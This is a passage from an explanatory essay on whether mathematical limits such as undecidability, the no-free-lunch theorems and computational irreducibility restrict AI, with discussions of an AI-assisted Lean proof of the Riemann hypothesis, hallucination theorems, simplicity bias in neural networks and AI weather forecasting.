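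Such predictions have a poor record, and AI systems are now helping with the remaining machines. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026) reports that contributors solved 65 six-state machines in August 2026. The pace rose clearly in September, which BusyBeaverWiki attributes largely to AI solvers. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines remained unsolved on 30 October, counting equivalent ones once. Antihydra and more than a dozen others with Collatz-like rules were among them.

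It can also be hard to show that a machine halts. The current six-state record holder stops, but only after a number of steps far larger than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of the one below. That is too many steps to simulate one by one, so proving that it stops requires a mathematical shortcut.

### Theorem proving

Whether a statement has a proof is also undecidable. If a program halts, there is a proof in a theory such as arithmetic that it halts, which lists every step of the run. If the program doesn't halt, there is no such proof, provided the theory proves only true statements. So an algorithm that decided which statements are provable would solve the halting problem.

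A computer can check a proof by going through its steps one by one. Provability is therefore semidecidable, like the halting problem, because a search through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one if it exists. But such a search would be hopelessly slow in practice, since there are almost 10^99 possible versions of a single 50-character line when each character can be any of 95.

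Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, used the undecidability of provability to argue that open questions in mathematics will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that they are difficult for people. They examined three results that computers had helped to find and argued that all three came from brute-force search. They noted that the results were logically simple statements, of the kind a single finite example can establish. They listed among the typical open questions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth estimate.

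On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. In his account, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge wanted to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

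Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean, a proof assistant. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The accompanying four-page note contains no proof, because Alpöge had not yet mastered all the surrounding mathematics and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts the AI's explanation at more than 250,000 pages.

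The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), discusses four conditions.

1. The statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
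3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel, the program that checks each logical step, accepted it, and so did several independent checkers. Two of those come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. In Sutherland's tests, one independent checker finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes, whereas people had been looking for a proof for 167 years.

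On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it. Nobody knows whether a much shorter proof exists, but this version is still useful. Rubinstein has also drafted a human-readable guide with help from several AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality (an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes) and two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the functions used to define L-functions. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the main inequality to thirteen further statements that it did not prove, so readers still needed the Lean code for the complete argument.

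The proof also settles a case of the halting problem. Blanchard and colleagues note that programmers have built a Turing machine with 744 states that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. We now know that this machine runs forever, which nobody could have learned by watching it run.

The proof counts against using the undecidability of provability to predict which open questions AI will fail to answer, though it doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which concerns all statements together. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about infinitely many numbers, so no finite example could have established it, unlike the three results that Dean and Naibo examined. Blind enumeration could not have found a proof of this length either. Dean and Naibo's argument depends on the premise that the undecidability of provability accurately measures how hard open questions are to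 settle, and this premise now looks doubtful for the questions mathematicians ask.

The Riemann hypothesis is not the only success. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean. On 6 October, the company announced 722 manuscripts that, according to Häggström, each solve a well-known and important open problem. These figures don't give a success rate, since they leave out the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve.

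Undecidability limits what we can learn from a failed search. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, according to Scientific American. Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new partial result, but the mathematician James Maynard saw no path from those approaches to the hypothesis itself. At that point, nobody could tell from the failures whether a proof existed.

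A given theory can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Programmers have built a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF can't prove that it never halts. A mathematician or an AI could settle the question only by accepting some stronger assumption. Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't determine even the value of S(20). So far, though, few of the statements that people most want to prove have turned out to be neither provable nor disprovable from the standard axioms.

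### Is hallucination inevitable?

A similar dispute concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that computability theory makes this unavoidable. They modeled the truth as a computable function f that gives the correct answer to every possible question, and a language model as a computable function that always returns some answer. The model hallucinates wherever its answer differs from f. They proved that for any collection of models that a program can list, there is an f for which every model in the collection hallucinates on infinitely many questions, however much training it receives.

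The proof uses the same diagonal method as Turing's. We list all the models, at every stage of their training, as h1, h2, h3 and so on, and number all possible questions. We then choose the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of every model up to that number in the list. The correct answer to question 2, for example, differs from the answers of both h1 and h2. Model h5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question.

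This f is built to disagree with the models, and the theorem gives no reason to think that facts about medicine or history behave like it. The theorem also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer. In the ordinary sense, a model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is useless. A better model would behave like a three-way tester, answering when it has good grounds and declining when it doesn't.

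Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang (2025) replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal theorem but assume that questions come from a probability distribution. They prove that training can then make the probability of a hallucination as low as desired, if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

Both theorems can hold because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. If question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, then a model that is wrong on every question after the 30th makes a mistake about once in a billion questions. For any distribution over questions of finite length, some finite set of questions covers all but a billionth of the probability, and a large enough table could store their answers.

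The table could also be far too large to build or fill with correct answers, so the existence of such a model doesn't mean anyone can train it. The guarantee weakens if users start asking questions that were rare in training. Still, the reply shows that the diagonal argument can't explain the mistakes current models make on ordinary questions. Those mistakes must come from the data, the training method or the model's limited capacity.

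### Finite memory

All the undecidability theorems above assume unlimited memory. Valmari notes that without this assumption everything in his C++ setting would be decidable. A computer with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b states. If it receives no outside input and runs for more than 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. A second computer could detect this by simulating two copies of the first, one at twice the speed of the other, and checking whether they are ever in the same state. This takes only a little more than twice the first computer's memory.

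So the halting problem for real computers is decidable, but checking their states one by one is useless for most of them. A device with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states. A machine that checked 10^18 of them per second could need more than 10^54 times the age of the universe. Whether a statement has a proof of at most a million characters is also decidable, because there are only finitely many texts to check, but checking them one by one would take far too long.

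However, a proof that a problem is undecidable doesn't establish how much time its finite version needs. Zhang makes this point about cryptography, where designers would like to base codes on problems that no AI can solve. One possible code hides a secret string of bits behind a system of quadratic equations. Solving such equations in unrestricted whole numbers is undecidable, but an attacker looking for a string of fixed length can in principle try every possibility. The code is therefore secure only if no fast method exists, a separate assumption that the undecidability theorem doesn't support.

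A fast method can exist even when brute force is impractical. At 10^18 steps per second, simulating the five-state Turing machine Skelet #1 until it starts to repeat would take more than 10^26 years. Coq can check the proof that it never halts, together with the proofs for all the other five-state machines, in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

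## Are the functions worth learning compressible?

No physical object could hold a description of a typical function that takes 300 bits as input. This is an obstacle to AI only if the functions intelligence requires resemble typical ones. Schlereth assumes they do when he calls most real-world problems incompressible. A version of this argument in machine learning rests on the "no free lunch" theorems.

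### No free lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved the best-known of these theorems in 1996. It concerns supervised learning, in which a learner receives correctly labelled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. If every possible yes-or-no labelling is equally likely, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen.

Suppose a learner has to label each of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs "yes" or "no", and is given the correct labels for 64 of them. The other 64 inputs could have any labels, so 2^64 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^19, fit the training data. For any one unseen input, exactly half of these functions give "yes" and half give "no". If all the functions are equally likely, either prediction has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

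The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s, where Wolpert's assumption makes the next element as likely to be 0 as 1.

A different version, in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, assumes nothing about how likely each function is. It states that for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly and another learner would succeed. This is a worst-case result, so it matters in practice only if someone needs the learner to do that task.

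Both versions show that a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the same data. No bias helps with every function, but one might suit most of the tasks people care about if those tasks have enough in common. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do, because real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks have a matching bias towards simple functions.

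### Compressing the labels

Goldblum and colleagues first prove their own no free lunch theorem, which connects learning to compression. Suppose a classifier p assigns a probability to each possible label of each input.

1. A technique called arithmetic coding stores an outcome of probability q in about −log2 q bits. Labels therefore take up little space if the classifier gives them high probabilities.
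2. Anyone who has the inputs X can recover the labels Y from this code and a description of the classifier. For n examples, this gives K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + c)/n. Here K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels when given the inputs, and c is a small constant. CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over the correct labels.
3. Random labels from C classes are almost certainly incompressible, by the same counting argument as for coin tosses, so n of them take about n log2 C bits.
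4. A short classifier that fitted random labels well would compress them. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n)(K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + log2(1/δ) + c).

Wolpert's theorem is about unseen examples, while this one limits how well a classifier of a given size can fit even its training examples. If 50,000 examples are randomly labelled from ten classes, guessing gives a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Ignoring the constant, a 10,000-bit classifier can't get below about 2.16, which it would reach by memorising about 3,000 of the labels and guessing the rest.

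The inequality in step 2 also implies that if a short classifier fits some real labels well, those labels are compressible. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equally common classes, such as cats and trucks. Each label takes log2 10, or 3.32 bits, so the labels take about 166,000 bits uncompressed. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 70% on every image, encoding each label with it takes 0.51 bits, or about 26,000 bits in total. If the classifier's parameters take 10,000 bits and its code 20,000, the whole description takes about 56,000 bits, a third of the original. The chance that random labels would compress this far is less than 1 in 10^33,000.

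The parameters and the 70% are made up for illustration, but 20,000 bits is about what Goldblum and colleagues needed for their code. To keep the parameters short, they trained an image network in a random subspace, where 2,000 to 5,000 adjustable numbers determined all its weights, and they rounded those numbers. This method compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, far enough to rule out random labels. A similar method worked on most of the tabular (spreadsheet-like) datasets they tried. They had made the classes in these datasets equally common, so the savings did not come from some labels being more frequent than others.

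They also compressed raw data with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. The chance of random data of the same original size shrinking this far is below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. When they shuffled the reviews data before compressing it, it shrank only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. Shuffling made less difference to LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, whose compressed size rose from 8.36 to 9.69 gigabytes.

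### From short descriptions to good predictions

A classifier that fits its training examples may still fail on new ones, because it may have fitted them by luck. A short description limits how much luck can contribute. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). A learner chooses among many classifiers, so we have to allow for all of them. We can do this by giving each classifier with a K-bit description a share 2^(−K) of the total risk δ that we are willing to accept. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use:

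true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a hypothesis of 10,000 bits, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, K ln 2 is 6,931 and ln(1/0.05) is 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives 0.069, whose square root is about 0.26. So if the hypothesis makes no mistakes in training, it will be wrong on at most about 26% of new images from the same source, whereas random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time. Counting another 20,000 bits of code raises the gap to 0.46. Beyond about 144,000 bits, the gap exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits uncompressed, so the bound is useful only if the weights compress drastically.

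Goldblum and colleagues tested this with small convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. They trained the networks on tabular data about subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, turning each row into an image with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special connection, but the networks still performed well, and the bound came close to their measured error. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a bias towards simplicity accounts for almost all of this success.

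That conclusion goes further than the bound supports. The compression method comes from *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022). In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined what makes its bounds tight. They found that the compressed networks make many mistakes on their own training data, and that this training error makes up most of the bound. The complexity term hardly changes as the training set grows, both for CIFAR-10 and for the much easier handwritten digits of MNIST. The bound is still a valid guarantee for the compressed network, but its closeness to the true error doesn't show that simplicity caused the network to generalise.

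The same formula gives a stronger result, that a program can choose between learners by testing them on validation examples. Suppose it tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 examples. With 99% confidence, the formula puts the chosen model's true error at most 2.4 percentage points above its validation error. (Goldblum and colleagues state a looser figure of 3.4.) The margin is this small because the formula depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. This result counts against the argument, sometimes based on the no free lunch theorems, that a human expert has to pick a suitable method for each problem.

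They also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet alone scored 93.8%, ViT-B/16 alone scored 72.0%, and the combination scored 93.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the scores were 69.8%, 81.1% and 81.1%. The combination matched the better network on both datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, below GoogLeNet's 75.2%.

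### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same bias in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with their complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

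GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text. To separate the effects of training from those of design, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from trained and untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. In this test, they measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest string that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
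|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 Base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2 Medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2 Large | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even untrained models differ from chance with extremely high statistical confidence, but the difference is less than 0.4% and is statistically clear only because the sample is so large. Training reduced the mean by 38% to 53%, so nearly all of the effect in this test came from the data.

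Stronger evidence for a built-in bias comes from small networks that compute yes-or-no functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave random weights to a network with seven binary inputs. The network could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions, but those that came up often were all simple. It remained unclear whether this bias was why such networks learn well, because nobody had a good way to change it and see what happened.

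Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of networks' bias towards simplicity by changing the spread of their initial weights. In networks with a tanh activation function, a wider spread weakens the bias. They trained networks with different spreads on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made far more errors. When it was very complex, all the networks did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as Wolpert's theorem predicts.

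The size of the bias toward simple functions matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and in the standard network the probability of any one function falls roughly as 2^(−K). These effects cancel, so before training each level of complexity is about equally likely, and the training data can determine the right one. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network still tended to settle on ones more complex than the target.

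Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a wider spread of initial weights led to more errors. Zhang and Louis estimated how likely a network with random weights is to fit a given training set, and used this to calculate an error bound. The bound correctly ranked MNIST, a set of clothing images and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and it rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels. However, the estimate relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which leaves out how real networks learn new features. Mingard and colleagues say their result explains why large networks generalise at all, but not why some generalise much better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that arise during training.

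### Why the world may supply simple functions

A bias towards simplicity helps only if the functions people need are simple. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that physics gives a reason to expect this. The equations for energy in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws hold at every place and time.

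Each of these properties greatly reduces the number of parameters needed to describe data. Consider 1,000 successive air-pressure readings from a microphone. An arbitrary probability distribution over them would take an astronomical number of parameters to describe. If the logarithm of the probability is a polynomial of degree 2, about 500,000 are enough. If it is also true that only neighbouring readings interact directly, a few thousand are enough, or three if the rule is the same at every moment. Lin and colleagues note that the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics define the probability distribution for images of galaxies.

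The individual images are not that simple. An instruction to toss a coin a billion times is short, but the resulting record is almost certainly incompressible. A learner usually needs only the rule behind the data, so noise doesn't prevent it from finding a short description of that rule. Lin and colleagues also point out that a simple law doesn't always produce simple data. If some variables are missing, or if an instrument records a complicated mixture of them, the distribution of the recorded data can be very complicated.

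Another problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The laws of physics may give a short description of every cat photograph, but nobody could classify photographs by simulating the universe. A practical system needs a function that is quick to compute and has a short description. The computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and colleagues, who have studied what such functions have in common, call a function of d variables "compositionally sparse" if it is built from parts that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than some power of d. Poggio and Maia Fraser proposed in 2024 that every efficiently computable function has this property. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof.

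The proof lays out a Turing machine's run as a grid, with one row per step. Each square's contents depend only on a few squares in the row above and the machine's state, so a small circuit can compute them. If the run is short, the whole grid of circuits has a manageable size. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) then replaces each logic gate with a few artificial neurons, which gives a deep neural network that computes the same function.

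Depth matters because it lets the network follow the function's structure. Poggio gives the example of multiplying eight numbers, which a network can do in pairs with seven multiplications. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons can approximate one multiplication as closely as desired, so 28 neurons are enough. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^8, or 256. For 100 numbers, the deep network needs about 400 neurons, while the network with a single hidden layer needs more than 10^30.

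The theorem shows that a reasonably small network can represent any function that is quick to compute, not that the world is simple. Functions that are quick to compute must exist for the tasks people already do, unless brains rely on noncomputable physics, because no brain could store the lookup table for a typical function of 300 bits.

Even if a small network exists, training may not find it. Danhofer and colleagues point out that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some compositionally sparse functions are infeasible to learn from examples alone. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) accepts that the functions we care about are a tiny subset of all functions, but argues that the more interesting question is how networks find the ones that work.

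### Selection, shortcuts and arbitrary facts

The evidence from datasets has a selection problem, because researchers collect data on things they expect to follow patterns, such as flight delays, rather than on coin tosses. The compressibility of popular datasets therefore doesn't show what share of all real problems is compressible. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their findings hold for all datasets. This selection matters little for human-level AI, because the tasks it has to do are ones that people can do. It matters more for predictions about questions that nobody has answered, since some of them may have no short answer.

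Simplicity can also lead a learner to the wrong function. Suppose all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A rule based on the colour of the ground is simpler than one based on the shape of the animal. It would also pass a test on new photographs from the same collection, but it would misclassify a cow on a beach. The generalisation bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

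*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this risk is greatest for hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve vision, so a trivial solution probably relies on a shortcut. The paper proposes training a small network first. If that network succeeds on a difficult task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut, and the small network's results can help decide how much weight to give each example when training a larger network. More varied data also help, because once the training set includes cows on beaches, the colour rule needs a list of exceptions and may no longer be the shorter one. So the simplest function that fits a narrow dataset may work poorly outside it, even when the function we want is also fairly simple.

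Finally, some useful knowledge is close to random. One person's birthday gives almost no information about a stranger's, so Wolpert's theorem is a good description of a learner trying to predict birthdays it has never seen. The learner has to store them or look them up. But the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of facts, while the table for a typical function doubles in size with every added bit of input. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of all eight billion people on Earth would take about 8.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

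## When is a partial or approximate description good enough?

The theorems about Kolmogorov complexity concern exact descriptions, but most tasks allow some error. A weather forecast is still useful if it is off by a degree, and a sentence can have several good translations. The practical limits therefore depend on how much shorter a description can be when small errors are allowed.

### Measuring approximation

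A function g approximates a function f well if it rarely misses by much. To make this precise, choose a tolerated error ε, a tolerated failure rate δ and a probability distribution over inputs. Then g is good enough if

P(d(f(x), g(x)) > ε) ≤ δ, for an input x drawn from the distribution,

where d is the size of the error. A temperature forecast that is within 2 degrees on 95% of days meets this standard with ε = 2 and δ = 0.05.

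Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe data when the copy may differ from the original by some average amount. For a long record of fair coin tosses in which a fraction D of the results may be wrong, the minimum is 1 − H(D) bits per toss, where H(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D).

Suppose we have a record of a million fair coin tosses and accept errors in 1% of them. The binary entropy H(0.01) is about 0.081, so the description shrinks from 1,000,000 bits to about 919,000, a saving of 8%. Now take a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1, except that a random 1% of them have flipped. An exact description has to list the flips, which takes about 81,000 bits. If we accept errors in 1% of the bits, we only need a program that prints "01" half a million times, which might take a hundred bits. Tolerating error shortens the description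 by a much larger fraction when the data consist of a simple rule plus noise than when there is no rule.

Approximation does not make typical functions practical to describe. For a typical function with a 300-bit input, even a description that may be wrong on 49% of inputs, barely better than guessing, needs about 6 × 10^86 bits. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

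### The universal approximation theorem

People who think neural networks can reach general intelligence often cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. In its modern form, the theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error tolerance above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function on the whole set. The neurons can use any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

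For example, a neural network can approximate a sine wave with straight segments. A common type of neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. Adding the outputs of such neurons produces a curve made of straight segments, with one neuron for each change of slope. A segment of width h differs from the sine wave by at most h²/8, so 71 neurons are enough to approximate one full wave to within 0.001.

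The theorem sets no limit on how large the network may need to be. With 10 inputs, the same construction could need a grid of 71^10 cells, or about 3 × 10^18, unless the function has some structure that the network can use. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right weights, and it applies only to the chosen set of inputs. Beyond the end of the wave, the network in the example continues in a straight line, while the sine wave turns back. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram saw this failure when he trained small networks on one stretch of a similar curve. They reproduced the stretch but could not continue it, and larger networks and longer training did not help.

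### Computational irreducibility

Some processes seem to allow no shortcuts even when we know their rules exactly. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to go through every step. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and at every step each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new value to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. One of them, Rule 110, can imitate any Turing machine, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable.

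Wolfram concludes that AI will never solve all of science. In one experiment, he trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour, then tested how well it could continue new ones. Its predictions were usually right where the pattern was simple, but where the pattern was complicated they were often roughly right with the details wrong.

An approximate description may be all that anyone needs. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find simpler descriptions of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single symbol, which loses information. They then looked for a new rule that predicts the blocks. One step of the new rule always had to give the same result as running the original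 automaton for N steps and then grouping the cells.

They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but if we count a block of three cells as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so every unbroken run of 1s loses a cell at each end per step. We can therefore predict, without a simulation, that a run of 100 cells will vanish after 50 steps.

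Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so rule 110 is a stricter test. The only easily predictable description of rule 110 that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is trivial: the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. Their attempts failed for sixteen rules, including Wolfram's favourite, rule 30, possibly because the search ran out of computing power. The rule 110 result shows that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have predictable features, as the philosophy paper *Setting the demons loose* also argues, but these need not be the features people care about.

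Wolfram agrees that every irreducible system contains "pockets of reducibility", and he adds in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that brains get by in the world by exploiting them. If so, a machine can match people by exploiting the same pockets, and irreducibility limits both equally.

### Weather forecasting

The atmosphere is a good practical test because small errors in a forecast grow quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physics model that solves equations of motion and an AI model trained on past weather. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI model's errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller for forecasts several days ahead. Its rain forecasts are as good as those the physics model makes half a day to a day later. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate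 their strength.

The AI model achieves this with a coarser description of the world. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics model, which forecasters still need for fine detail.

Leaving out detail may be one reason for the AI models' success. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a standard toy model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the complete data at the shortest time steps were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Small, fast processes make errors grow rapidly, and a network trained without them can learn their average effect while avoiding that growth.

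The same pattern appears in Pangu-Weather, a real AI forecasting model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the hourly version does so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less controlled, because the hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error.

One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data would require about 10^30 years of records, but current models train on about 40 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the older calculations assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn a smooth rule that also covers days unlike any in the records.

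Forecasts for later dates have to be less specific because most of the information in the starting conditions is gone after about two weeks. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a new AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the physics-based system from week 2 to week 6. The model gives probabilities for broad conditions. On 29 November, for example, it favoured a Christmas week about 1 °C warmer than normal across much of Europe. This could help an energy company plan, but it isn't specific enough to predict whether it will rain on Christmas Day.

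The two-week limit may not be final. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that small adjustments to the starting conditions gave accurate forecasts of past weather for at least 33 days. The later weather was already on record, so the result shows that suitable starting conditions exist, but not that forecasters can find them in time.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

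Landgrebe and Smith deny that partial models of this kind can ever add up to general intelligence. Rapaport reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system.
4. So AGI is impossible.

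Simon (2023), in a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, calls the claim about modelling complex systems its linchpin. Landgrebe and Smith apply this claim very widely. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) reports their view that nobody can engineer a machine that rivals the cognitive performance of a crow.

They define a complex system as one that evolves, stays away from equilibrium, responds to its context, and has interdependent parts, overlapping forces and no fixed space of possible states. They say such systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one moment, so one can learn the whole distribution from a long enough record of the past. In a non-ergodic process, these averages can differ.

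In a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters, each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, over two rounds, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the median player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while a few very lucky players raise the average to about $13,000.

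This gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model. Each round's change in wealth follows the same distribution, so anyone who watches a single player for long enough can learn the two factors and their probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to generalise. Their argument depends on the stronger claim that real complex systems have no such stable regularities for a learner to use.

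Guarantees in machine learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution changes, good results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases. But a system can still work without a guarantee, so we need experiments to find out whether it fails.

### Forecasting record-breaking weather

Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, so record-breaking weather is one such experiment. Early evidence supported them. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three AI models underestimated how often the weather broke records and by how much. But each model was trained to give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. If 39, 40 and 44 °C are equally likely, the best such forecast is 41 °C, which is 3 °C too low whenever the temperature reaches 44 °C.

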